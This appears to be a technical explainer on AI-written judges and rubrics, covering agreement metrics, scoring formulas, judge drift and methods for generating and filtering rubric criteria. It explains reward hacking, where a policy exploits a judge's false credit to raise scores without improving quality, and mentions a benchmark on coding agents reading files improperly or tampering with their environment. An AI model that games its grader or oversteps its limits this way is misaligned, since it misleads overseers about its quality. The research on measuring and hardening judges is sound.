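# AI-written judges and rubrics: how they are made, calibrated and kept valid

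## What an AI-written judge is, and how its agreement with people is measured

An AI-written judge is an automatic grader that scores an AI system's output using material written partly or entirely by a language model. This material can be the criteria, the instructions for applying them, or a program that computes the score. Usually a language model does the grading too. Developers use these judges to compare systems, check new versions before release, and produce scores for training other models. Most of the research dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it has appeared only as preprints.

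A short program can grade many tasks, for example by comparing the answer to an arithmetic problem with the correct number or by running a piece of software against a set of tests. No such program can grade a reply to "explain my father's blood test to him", which has many good answers and no answer key. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, when they built a set of open-ended test questions for chatbots. Scoring rules were extremely hard to write, and older measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, did not work on such questions. So they gave the question and the answer to a capable large language model (LLM) and asked it for a grade, a practice they called "LLM-as-a-judge".

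An overall grade of 7 out of 10 does not show which faults lowered the grade. Researchers therefore borrowed the rubric from school and university marking. A rubric is a set of criteria, usually with weights. Each criterion is one checkable statement about an output, which a grader usually marks "met" or "not met". A rubric for the blood-test question might contain "explains that the potassium reading is above the normal range" and "advises a repeat test". The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic grading, which gives one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. Most work on training uses atomic rubrics.

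Rubrics work best when they fit the question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found that training against one generic list of criteria gave worse results than training against a separate rubric for each prompt. But a training set can hold tens of thousands of prompts, and hardly any field has experts with the time to write that many rubrics. Hence the rubric writer, a model that produces the criteria, sometimes from a reference answer and sometimes from the prompt alone. It may or may not be the same model as the judge, which decides whether an output meets each criterion. (Many papers call the judge a verifier or grader.)

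### How models took over the grading

Models took over this work one part at a time. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles by hand and had a model use one of them to pick the better of two responses. They mixed those choices with human judgments of helpfulness, trained a second model on the mixture, and used its scores as the reward in further training. Six months later, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human graders about as often as the graders agreed with one another.

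*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the same model, Llama 2 70B, to write answers and to grade them. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and graded them on a five-point scale, following instructions written by the researchers. It was then trained on the contrast between its best and worst answers. After two such rounds, its choices between pairs of answers matched human rankings 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%.

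In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues had models write the criteria as well. OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, working from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their best variant scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on plain 1–10 ratings. GPT-4o-mini also judged that test, so part of the gain may come from fitting that particular judge.

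### Criteria, verdicts and the rule that combines them

An evaluator consists of the criteria, the judge, the prompt, any code, and the rule that combines verdicts into a score. The criteria, the verdicts and the combining rule can each be wrong while the other two are right. The criteria may leave out something important, so an answer can meet all of them and still contain a dangerous falsehood. The judge may reach a wrong verdict, for example by giving credit when an answer meets only one of a criterion's two requirements. The rule may weight correct verdicts badly.

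Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out a common form of that rule. Desirable properties carry positive weights and faults carry negative ones. The score adds the weights of the positive criteria that the response meets to the absolute weights of the faults it avoids, and divides by the sum of all absolute weights:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

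Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion is met and 0 if not. Suppose the blood-test rubric gives 5 points for explaining the potassium reading, 3 for advising a repeat test, and −2 for naming a disease that the results cannot establish. An answer that explains the reading, omits the repeat test and names no disease scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

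*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software of the same name that uses a different rule. It subtracts penalties from the points earned, divides by the total of the positive weights alone, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The same answer then scores 5/8, or 0.625. The difference is larger for a blank page, which earns 0.2 under the first rule because it avoids every fault, but 0 under the second. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using no formula and having the judge read all the criteria and return a single rating from 1 to 10. This gave their best results overall, but nobody can trace the rating back to particular criteria.

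Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of correct answers. In the set-up of Gunjal and colleagues, the policy (the model under training) writes sixteen responses to a prompt, and the judge grades each one. The training algorithm then makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more probable and responses like the lower-scoring ones less so, and the cycle repeats with other prompts. If the judge checks every criterion separately, one pass through 20,000 prompts with 7 to 20 criteria each takes between 2.2 and 6.4 million verdicts, too many for people to give. The policy learns only from this proxy score, a stand-in for quality, so when the two differ, training improves the score rather than the quality. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises the proxy score while quality stays the same or falls.

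### Raw agreement, false credit and false rejection

To find out whether a judge's verdicts are right, researchers have qualified people grade a sample of the same outputs and compare the judge's verdicts with these expert labels. Take an invented case in which the experts and the judge each give 100 verdicts:

| | Experts: met | Experts: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: met** | 76 | 14 | 90 |
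| **Judge: not met** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the experts agree, here 76 + 6 out of 100, or 82%. The other 18 are 14 cases of false credit, where the judge accepts what the experts reject, and 4 of false rejection, where it rejects what they accept. False credit makes up 14% of all verdicts but 70% of the 20 that the experts marked "not met", so raw agreement can be 82% even when the judge accepts most of what the experts reject.

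In training, the direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number, because a policy can exploit false credit. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with the majority vote of a reference panel of three stronger models from different companies. On science criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel in 75.8% of all verdicts, gave false credit in 19.8% and made false rejections in 4.4%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, gave false credit in 31.0% and made false rejections in 1.5%. Such a panel is a better standard than the training judge, but it can still be wrong.

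### Correcting for chance

Much of the 82% in the invented table comes free. A judge that answered "met" every time, without reading anything, would agree with these experts on 80 verdicts out of 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement one would expect by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

Suppose the judge marked 90% of cases "met" and the experts marked 80%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would mark "met" in 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of cases and "not met" in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%, so chance agreement is 74%. With observed agreement of 82%, kappa is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31, which means the judge's agreement with the experts is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect.

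Published figures show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. Across 13 healthcare studies reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. One study in the review had 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges with each other on 931 criteria for research reports and found 78.5% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.53.

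Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all labels are the same. Chance agreement is then close to 1, so kappa's denominator is close to zero and a few disagreements can push the result to zero or below. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on improper file reading. Its kappa was −0.01 on tampering with the system environment, which hardly ever occurred, even though raw agreement was high. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures, which is good practice for anyone who publishes a kappa.

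A kappa also needs a human baseline, because experts disagree among themselves. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the human graders reached 0.801 with one another, and a judge could hardly be expected to do much better. Zheng and colleagues (2023) also measured agreement between humans. GPT-4 matched a human's choice between two answers 85% of the time, and two humans matched each other 81% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Those figures exclude ties. With ties as a third option, they fall to 66% and 63%, against a chance level of 33%.

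### Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy

Medical benchmarks often use macro-F1 instead, following HealthBench. F1 for the label "met" is twice the number of verdicts on which both sides say "met", divided by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements. In the invented table, this is 152 / (152 + 18), or 0.89. For "not met" it is 12 / (12 + 18), or 0.40. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.65. Both labels count equally, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, so good results on the common label cannot mask poor results on the rarer one. *LiveMedBench* (2026) first computes macro-F1 between two physicians to establish how hard the grading is. The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel scored 0.79 to 0.81 against human graders, which is in the range that human graders reach with each other on comparable benchmarks.

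*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) objects that macro-F1 and kappa still shift with the proportion of "met" labels in the sample, even if the judge behaves the same. It recommends balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of truly met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. For the invented judge these shares are 95% and 30%, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.625. The table compares the invented judge with the one that always answers "met".

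| Measure | Invented judge | Always "met" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 82% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.625 | 0.50 |

Collot and colleagues base their case for balanced accuracy on a short derivation. If a model truly meets a share $x$ of its criteria, the judge will report $0.95x + 0.70(1-x)$. The constant cancels when two models are compared, so the measured difference is the true difference times 0.95 − 0.70, or 0.25. A real gap of 20 points would show up as 5. That factor, Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so balanced accuracy shows how much a judge shrinks real differences. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for raw agreement. The margin over macro-F1 is modest, and the simulation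 drew judges at random from the whole range, including some worse than chance. Collot and colleagues also reject kappa because it measures consistency between two raters rather than accuracy against the truth. That objection holds where the labels are beyond dispute, but where two physicians would differ, the expert who supplies the labels is one more rater, and kappa is still useful.

### Rank correlation

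When only the order of the answers matters, Spearman's rank correlation is a suitable measure. It replaces scores with ranks and measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). A judge that scores every answer two points lower than the experts do has a rank correlation of 1 with them, even though none of its scores match theirs.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules mark nine models' answers to trivia questions. Judges with more than 90% raw agreement with people could still give a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human one. One of the rules, which accepted any response containing the reference answer, ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did (a correlation of 0.99), although its chance-corrected agreement with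 them on single answers was only 0.64. Such a rule can be used to choose the best of nine models, but it would be a poor way to decide whether one of them clears a pass mark.

A judge can rank models well without ranking several answers to the same prompt well, and training depends on ranking answers. The self-rewarding model of Yuan and colleagues agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, but its Spearman correlation with those rankings was only 0.349, and it reproduced the full human order for 14.3% of prompts.

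### Four causes of judge drift

Each of these figures describes one judge on one sample at one time. Judge drift is the loss of an evaluator's agreement with expert labels over time. It has four causes, which need different remedies.

*The policy adapts to the judge.* Mahmoud and colleagues measured the error rates quoted above on responses from the policy before training. Training then favours responses the judge scores highly, even when the score is wrong. The policy's responses therefore come to cluster where the judge is least accurate, although the judge itself has not changed.

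*The cases change.* Suppose harder questions arrive and experts mark only half the criteria as met. If the invented judge still agrees with them on 95% of met criteria and 30% of unmet ones, its raw agreement drops from 82% to 62.5%. Unfamiliar material may also raise its error rates. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge whose developers expected trouble mainly with titles newly added to their catalogue, so they weighted their weekly human checks towards those titles. The judge held up during the reported trial.

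*The judge model changes.* Many judges run on a company's servers, and the company can replace the model without notice. A colleague can also edit the scoring prompt. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that a fall in scores may then mean either that the product got worse or that the judge got stricter. Li proposes having the current judge regularly regrade an anchor set, a collection of items with trusted human labels. The items and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the results indicates that the judge has changed.

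*People's standards change.* When clinicians revise their guidance, an answer that experts accepted last year can become wrong. An anchor set cannot reveal this, because its labels record last year's opinions. The judge can still match those labels while disagreeing with what the same experts would say now, so detecting the change requires new labels.

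## Having a model write the rubric

A developer who has a model write the criteria must choose what to show it, how to improve its first draft and which criteria to throw away.

The simplest method is to show the model only the question. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both rubric writer and judge. The test used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which a judge must pick the better of two answers to a hard question in reasoning, mathematics, coding or general knowledge. GPT-4o picked the better answer in 55.6% of pairs without a rubric, but in only 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the question alone, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

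Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria, which add noise or distract the judge. Ties may also have contributed, because a response wins under their scoring rule only if its total is strictly higher, and a short list of generic criteria can easily give both responses the same total.

### What the rubric writer sees

The survey by Chen and colleagues groups rubrics by whether their criteria come from the task, from how models behave on it, or from outside knowledge such as statutes and professional guidelines. A model that sees only the question can draw only on the task and what it learned in training. For the blood-test question, it might produce "explains the results clearly", a criterion that almost any reply would meet.

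Gunjal and colleagues also gave the model a reference answer. Their prompt divides criteria into four categories. Essential criteria are facts and safety checks without which a response is invalid, and Important criteria concern key reasoning and completeness. Optional criteria cover style and extra depth, and Pitfall criteria describe common mistakes. The model returns a title, a description and a weight for each criterion. A reference answer provides facts the model might otherwise get wrong, but it can also lead the model to write criteria that only a similar answer can meet. Gunjal and colleagues therefore tell the model that the reference is ideal but not exhaustive, and to use it only as guidance.

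In *ARES* (2026), a model writes the question, the reference answer and the rubric together from one source document, so all three are based on the same facts. Harder questions get more criteria, and every rubric must list both merits and faults. The criteria describe the idea to look for, because a judge that looks for exact wording would reject a correct paraphrase.

Sample responses show the rubric writer how actual answers vary. When Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight of them, four of its own and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro, its accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 66.8%. In their other tests, on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers and with Llama 3.1 405B in place of GPT-4o, the judge still scored 1 to 2.4 points lower with such rubrics than with no rubric.

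### Contrasting a preferred response with a rejected one

Sample responses show how answers differ but not which differences matter to people. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that information by showing the rubric writer a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. The method has four steps.

1. They collect the pairs. Some come from existing preference data, where they take the highest-rated and lowest-rated response. For instruction following, they pair a response that satisfies every checkable constraint with one that does not. For science and medicine, two reward models (models trained to score responses) rank the answers of several other models.
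2. GPT-4.1-mini writes the rubric. It turns the prompt's explicit requirements, such as a paragraph limit, into "hard rules". Then it lists concrete differences between the two responses and restates each one as a general "principle".
3. A model judges the pair again with the rubric in front of it. Liu and colleagues keep the rubric only if this verdict matches the known preference.
4. They train one small model, Qwen3-8B, to write such rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them. New prompts therefore need no labelled pair.

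The filter in step 3 removes rubrics that lead the judge to the wrong response. Passing it doesn't show that a rubric helped, because a judge that already favoured the better response would pass with any rubric that didn't mislead it, and a judge that guessed would pass half the time. In science and medicine, the "known preference" is a judgment made by two models. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a similar procedure with the same kind of filter, but the model first profiles each response separately, then writes criteria that explain the difference between the profiles.

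The two trained models averaged 70.1 across a range of benchmarks, compared with 57.7 for an untrained Qwen3-8B that both wrote the rubrics and judged with them. Because training changed both the rubric writer and the judge, the comparison does not show how much the contrast or the filter contributed.

Another comparison by Liu and colleagues qualifies the JudgeBench result. GPT-4.1-mini wrote rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged with them, both without special training. The average score rose from 64.9 without rubrics to 71.3 with them. On a test of precise instructions it rose from 13.2 to 42.5, but on ordinary chat it fell from 89.6 to 79.6. A rubric probably helps most when the prompt contains explicit requirements that a judge might overlook. In one example, the user asked for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two judges without rubrics chose the longer, more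 vivid answer, which broke the limit. The trained judge had the limit in its rubric and chose correctly.

Liu and colleagues also forbid principles that mention particular facts, names or events, so that the criteria apply to any response. The drawback is that no principle for the blood-test question could mention potassium. Shen and colleagues instead tell their rubric writer to put the needed fact into the criterion. They give "mentions the capital city of Canada" as a bad criterion and "mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" as a good one, because the judge can check the second without knowing the answer.

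### A worked example: a walking tour

Suppose a user asks for a three-hour walking tour of an old town for two people in their seventies. A model drafts six criteria, and the developer tests them on a few responses from a stronger and a weaker model.

| Draft criterion | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Is clear and well organised | Every response meets it | Drop |
| Has rest breaks and a step-free route | Contains two requirements | Split in two |
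| Takes the walkers' age into account | Repeats the criterion above, more vaguely | Drop |
| Includes at least eight sights | The weaker model's responses meet it more often | Drop |
| States the distance between stops | None | Keep |
| Gives invented opening hours (a fault) | The judge cannot tell which hours are real | Add the real hours |

Splitting the second criterion matters because otherwise a tour with benches but two flights of steps would fail outright, or pass if the judge is lenient. The last criterion must list the true opening hours, because a judge that reads only the response cannot recognise an invented time. The rubric writer can supply those hours only if somebody gives it a source.

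The finished rubric has weights of 5 for rest breaks, 3 for a step-free route, 2 for stated distances and −4 for invented opening hours. Under the rule of Mahmoud and colleagues, a tour that has rest breaks and stated distances but includes steps scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 14 = 11/14, or 0.79, if it has no invented opening hours. If it does have them, it loses the 4 points for avoiding that fault and scores 7/14, or 0.5. The rule of Rao and Callison-Burch subtracts penalties and divides by the positive weights alone, so the tour scores 0.7 without invented opening hours and 0.3 with them.

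Shen and colleagues note that a developer can turn any negative criterion into a positive one. Here, adding "gives no invented opening hours" with a weight of 4 makes the two tours' scores 11/14 and 7/14. If the developer leaves the fault out instead, both tours score 7/10.

### From coarse criteria to fine ones

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built rubrics for about 110,000 questions in science, medicine, writing, instruction following and chat. Their procedure starts with broad criteria and adds harder ones.

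Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each write a rubric from the question, one response to it and a list of rules for good criteria. For example, each criterion must test one thing, and several graders should reach the same verdict on it. The response is included to keep the criteria close to what answers contain. A model then merges the rubrics, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts, so that the result does not depend on one model's blind spots.

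The merged rubric usually covers basic correctness, and strong responses all score well on it. Li and colleagues therefore give a model two of the highest-scoring responses and ask it what makes an answer exceptional rather than merely excellent. This adds stricter criteria to the rubric. For example, a rubric that required a program to be correct may now also require it to handle a particular edge case in linear time.

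*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes another way to gather viewpoints. A model plays several experts, such as a linguist and an AI researcher, and writes up to ten criteria in each role. A merging step then cuts the collection to at most twenty, removing duplicates and criteria that contradict one another.

To measure what each stage of their procedure contributes, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without instruction training, on successive versions of the rubrics. It scored 22.8 on HealthBench before training. The results afterwards were:

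| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5.1 in one step | 60.9 |
| With a sample response and writing rules | 63.8 |
| Merged from several models | 65.0 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 |

Every stage helped, but the simplest rubrics already accounted for 38.1 of the 43.4 points gained. Much of that gain may come from the base model simply learning to answer questions properly. Telling a passable answer from a bad one is also much easier than choosing between two GPT-4o answers, which may explain why simple rubrics did well here but badly on JudgeBench.

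Li and colleagues also wrote new rubrics for the questions that Gunjal and colleagues had used. Training on these raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. But they used newer models to write the rubrics, so the gain cannot be attributed to the procedure alone.

Li and colleagues dropped penalties for faults after adding them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the decline to judges' low accuracy on negative criteria. Their result supports using positive criteria when the judge is unreliable at identifying faults, but a rubric without penalties does not discourage a policy from inventing details such as opening hours unless a positive criterion covers the same point.

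### Splitting criteria until they separate responses

Shen and colleagues' method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, is based on the idea that a criterion is too broad if many different responses meet it, and that narrower criteria would show how those responses differ.

The rubric writer starts from the question and eight sample responses, and its first list has 7.4 criteria on average. A judge checks each criterion against the eight responses. If more than two of them meet it, the rubric writer proposes two narrower criteria. The procedure rejects a proposal that favours the output of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over that of GPT-4o, on the assumption that such a criterion rewards worse responses. It also rejects a proposal that a language model judges to contradict an existing criterion or overlap with it by roughly 70% or more in meaning. The cycle repeats until more than 15 proposals have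 been rejected. By the third round, the average list has about 20 criteria.

The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the judge picked the right response. The human preferences are 10,200 choices by users of a website for comparing chatbots. "Whitened" weights account for overlap between criteria.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, human preferences | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, human preferences |
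|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| From the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| With sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined, weights set by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Refined, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Only the refined rubrics beat having no rubric in all four columns. On JudgeBench with GPT-4o, however, most of the recovery from 42.9% to 73.3% came from the sample responses, before any refinement. When all the samples came from GPT-4o itself, the full procedure reached only 62.3%, less than unrefined rubrics achieved with samples from both models. With samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, it reached 72.4%. Shen and colleagues credit exposure to different styles of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model, answered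 correctly more often, and that its knowledge ended up in the criteria.

The limit of 15 rejected proposals was also the best of the four values that Shen and colleagues tried on JudgeBench, so the 73.3% may be slightly inflated. A separate test of the models they trained gives better evidence. Qwen3-4B scored 77.9 on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, before training. It scored 79.2 after training on unrefined rubrics written with sample responses, and 82.8 after training on refined rubrics with whitened weights.

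Splitting can also go too far. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a user wants an email that sells website speed optimisation and is as short as possible. The first draft of the rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The refined version has thirty. It rewards case studies, statistics, a metaphor, an outline of the process and the names of technical tools, and it replaces the word limit with a vague criterion about concise language. An email that met every criterion could hardly be short. Two of the criteria concern search-engine rankings, a repetition that the overlap check missed. For a riddle about how many apples are left, the procedure added a criterion that rewards imaginative storytelling. Shen and colleagues warn that splitting can produce criteria based on accidental features of the sample responses, and they rely on the overlap check and the stopping rule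 to limit this.

### Weighting overlapping criteria

Shen and colleagues support the method with a bound on the probability that a rubric picks the wrong response. In the simplest case, $m$ criteria have equal weights, each leans towards the better response by an average amount $\mu$, each has random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. Then

$$P(\text{wrong choice})\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right).$$

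The last fraction is the rubric's effective number of independent criteria. If the errors are unrelated, going from 7 criteria to 20 nearly triples this number. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the same expansion raises it only from 2.5 to 3.0. Adding criteria therefore helps only to the extent that they measure something the existing ones don't.

A model usually assigns the weights by importance, as in the categories of Gunjal and colleagues. Shen and colleagues instead compute weights from the overlap between criteria. They use responses without human labels to estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much verdicts on different criteria vary together. The weights are then proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Suppose verdicts on "has rest breaks" and "has benches along the route" have a correlation of 0.8, "states distances"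 is unrelated to both, and all three vary equally. The two overlapping criteria get weights of about 0.75 each, and "states distances" gets 1. Together, the overlapping criteria count about one and a half times as much as "states distances", instead of twice as much as they would with equal weights.

This correction is only partial. Two nearly identical criteria would still carry about 1.4 times the weight of one, so the rubric writer must also remove duplicates. The formula also doesn't account for importance. If a wrong dose makes a medical answer dangerous, the dosage criterion should outweigh the others regardless of overlap. Shen and colleagues recommend weights set by a model for rubrics with one dominant criterion. On JudgeBench with GPT-4o, whitened weights scored 0.9 points higher than model-set ones, a difference of about three pairs out of 350.

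### Testing criteria on actual responses

Criteria that read well often fail once judges apply them. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a test of financial research reports, models generated about 139 criteria per question. The paper kept a criterion only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview agreed on whether each of the ten reports on that question met it, and 25.5% survived. It then dropped another 1,087 that did not distinguish between reports, including 1,056 that every report met. This second cut widened the gap in pass rates between the top and bottom products from 25.6 to 36.4 points but left the products' ranking unchanged. Requiring unanimity also favours criteria that are easy to check over ones that need expert judgment.

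*Prosa* (2026), which compares 16 models on chats in Brazilian Portuguese, removes criteria that all the models pass or all fail. It also removes criteria whose verdict changes when the same judge repeats the check, and criteria that the two best models fail but the worst one passes. Such filters suit a comparison of finished models. In training, a criterion that every response meets may still be worth keeping if it guards against something serious, because the policy can stop meeting it later.

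A criterion can also separate responses without indicating which is better. *PReMISE* (2026) gives the example of length, which distinguishes many pairs, though people prefer the longer response only about half the time. The paper's method scores pairs with known human preferences on each criterion and keeps only the criteria on which the preferred response scores higher often enough.

When no preference data has been collected, responses from a stronger and a weaker model can be used instead. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) takes five responses from a strong model and three from a weak one, and subtracts the weak model's pass rate on each criterion from the strong model's. For example, if two of the five strong responses and all three weak ones meet the criterion "includes at least eight sights", the difference is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. *Rubricon* has a model draft five rubrics, keeps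 the one with the highest average difference, and later discards any criterion with a difference below −0.1.

Between these two steps they look for gaps in the rubric. They recover criteria from the four rejected drafts and check that every requirement in the prompt has a criterion. A model also writes deliberately bad responses whose flaws the rubric might miss, and then a response meant to satisfy every criterion. A reviewer model, which sees the task and the response but not the rubric, lists what is wrong or missing, and its findings become new criteria. In Tkachenko and colleagues' own comparison, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench when trained on these rubrics than when trained on rubrics made by recursive decomposition.

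Both methods assume that the stronger model's responses are better. Shen and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail where people value brevity, caution or an admission of uncertainty, and they recommend switching their filter off for such tasks or checking it against several strong models. For the walking tour, a strong model could easily write a long, polished itinerary that tires out two people in their seventies.

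## Checking a generated rubric against one written by experts

Researchers check whether a generated rubric has the right criteria by comparing it with one that experts have already written for the same prompt.

One common test matches the criteria one by one, counting how many of the experts' criteria also appear in the generated rubric and how many generated criteria have no counterpart among the experts'. The other test compares the scores the rubrics produce, regardless of wording. A judge scores the same responses with each rubric, and the researchers check whether the two sets of scores rank the responses in the same order.

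The two tests can disagree. For the blood-test question, "advises a repeat test" and "advises a repeat test within a week" look almost identical, but a reply that advises a repeat test without saying when meets only the first. Two unrelated criteria can also rank responses alike if careful answers tend to meet both.

### RubricBench: the same judge with three kinds of guidance

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets. The pairs cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety, and each comes with a human preference. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt from the instruction alone. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions, keeping only the criteria on which the annotators agreed. Most of the resulting rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

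Each judge then chose between the responses under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the expert rubric. The table shows how often it chose the response that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Expert rubric | Gain from expert over self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
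| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

The better judges reached about 58% accuracy with their own criteria, and expert criteria typically added about 27 points. More computation did not close the gap. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed near 57%. Further rounds of revision changed neither judge's accuracy by more than a point. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from each expert rubric.

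People did badly with the generated rubrics too. On a sample of 100 pairs, human annotators chose correctly 92% of the time using the expert rubrics, but 61% of the time using rubrics written by Gemini. Most of the problem therefore lies in the rubrics, although judges also make mistakes when they apply good ones.

In one benchmark prompt, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The expert rubric requires the response to ask for the missing rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge rejected the response that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%. Generated rubrics also misled judges on requests that a model should refuse, because the criteria rewarded doing what the user asked. Judges using them chose correctly on only 25% to 39% of the safety pairs, compared with 89% to 95% with expert criteria.

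The way Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs affects all these numbers. They kept a pair only if it was hard in at least one of three ways: the instruction contained several requirements, some of them unstated; the rejected response looked better, for example because it was at least 50% longer, better formatted or more confident in tone; or judge models made two or more reasoning errors when comparing the responses. A judge that favors long, polished answers will therefore often be wrong on these pairs, which probably explains why two of the judges scored well below the 50% expected from guessing.

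The 27-point gap would probably be smaller on everyday pairs, and the 58% is not an estimate of how a judge performs on them. On ordinary chat, Liu and colleagues' judge scored almost 90% without any rubric, which leaves little room for a rubric to improve it. The comparison between rubric sources is still fair because every condition used the same pairs.

### Matching the criteria one by one

Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely the generated rubrics resemble the expert ones. Suppose the experts wrote $M$ criteria, of which $H$ match at least one generated criterion, and the model wrote $K$ criteria, of which $U$ match none of the experts'. Then

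$$\text{recall}=\frac{H}{M},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{U}{K},\qquad \text{precision}=1-\frac{U}{K},$$

$$\text{structural F1}=\frac{2\times\text{recall}\times\text{precision}}{\text{recall}+\text{precision}}.$$

Suppose a physician writes 5 criteria for the blood-test question and a model writes 8. Three of the physician's criteria have a match in the model's list, and 5 of the model's have no match in the physician's. Recall is 3/5, or 0.60. The hallucination rate is 5/8, so precision is 3/8, or 0.375, and structural F1 is about 0.46. The model could raise recall by writing a longer list, but every extra criterion without a match would lower precision.

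The five methods that Zhang and colleagues tested recovered 26% to 54% of the expert criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria the methods generated matched no expert criterion. Structural F1 ranged from 24.8 to 38.3 out of 100. CheckEval, the method with the best recall, starts from broad criteria that people have chosen.

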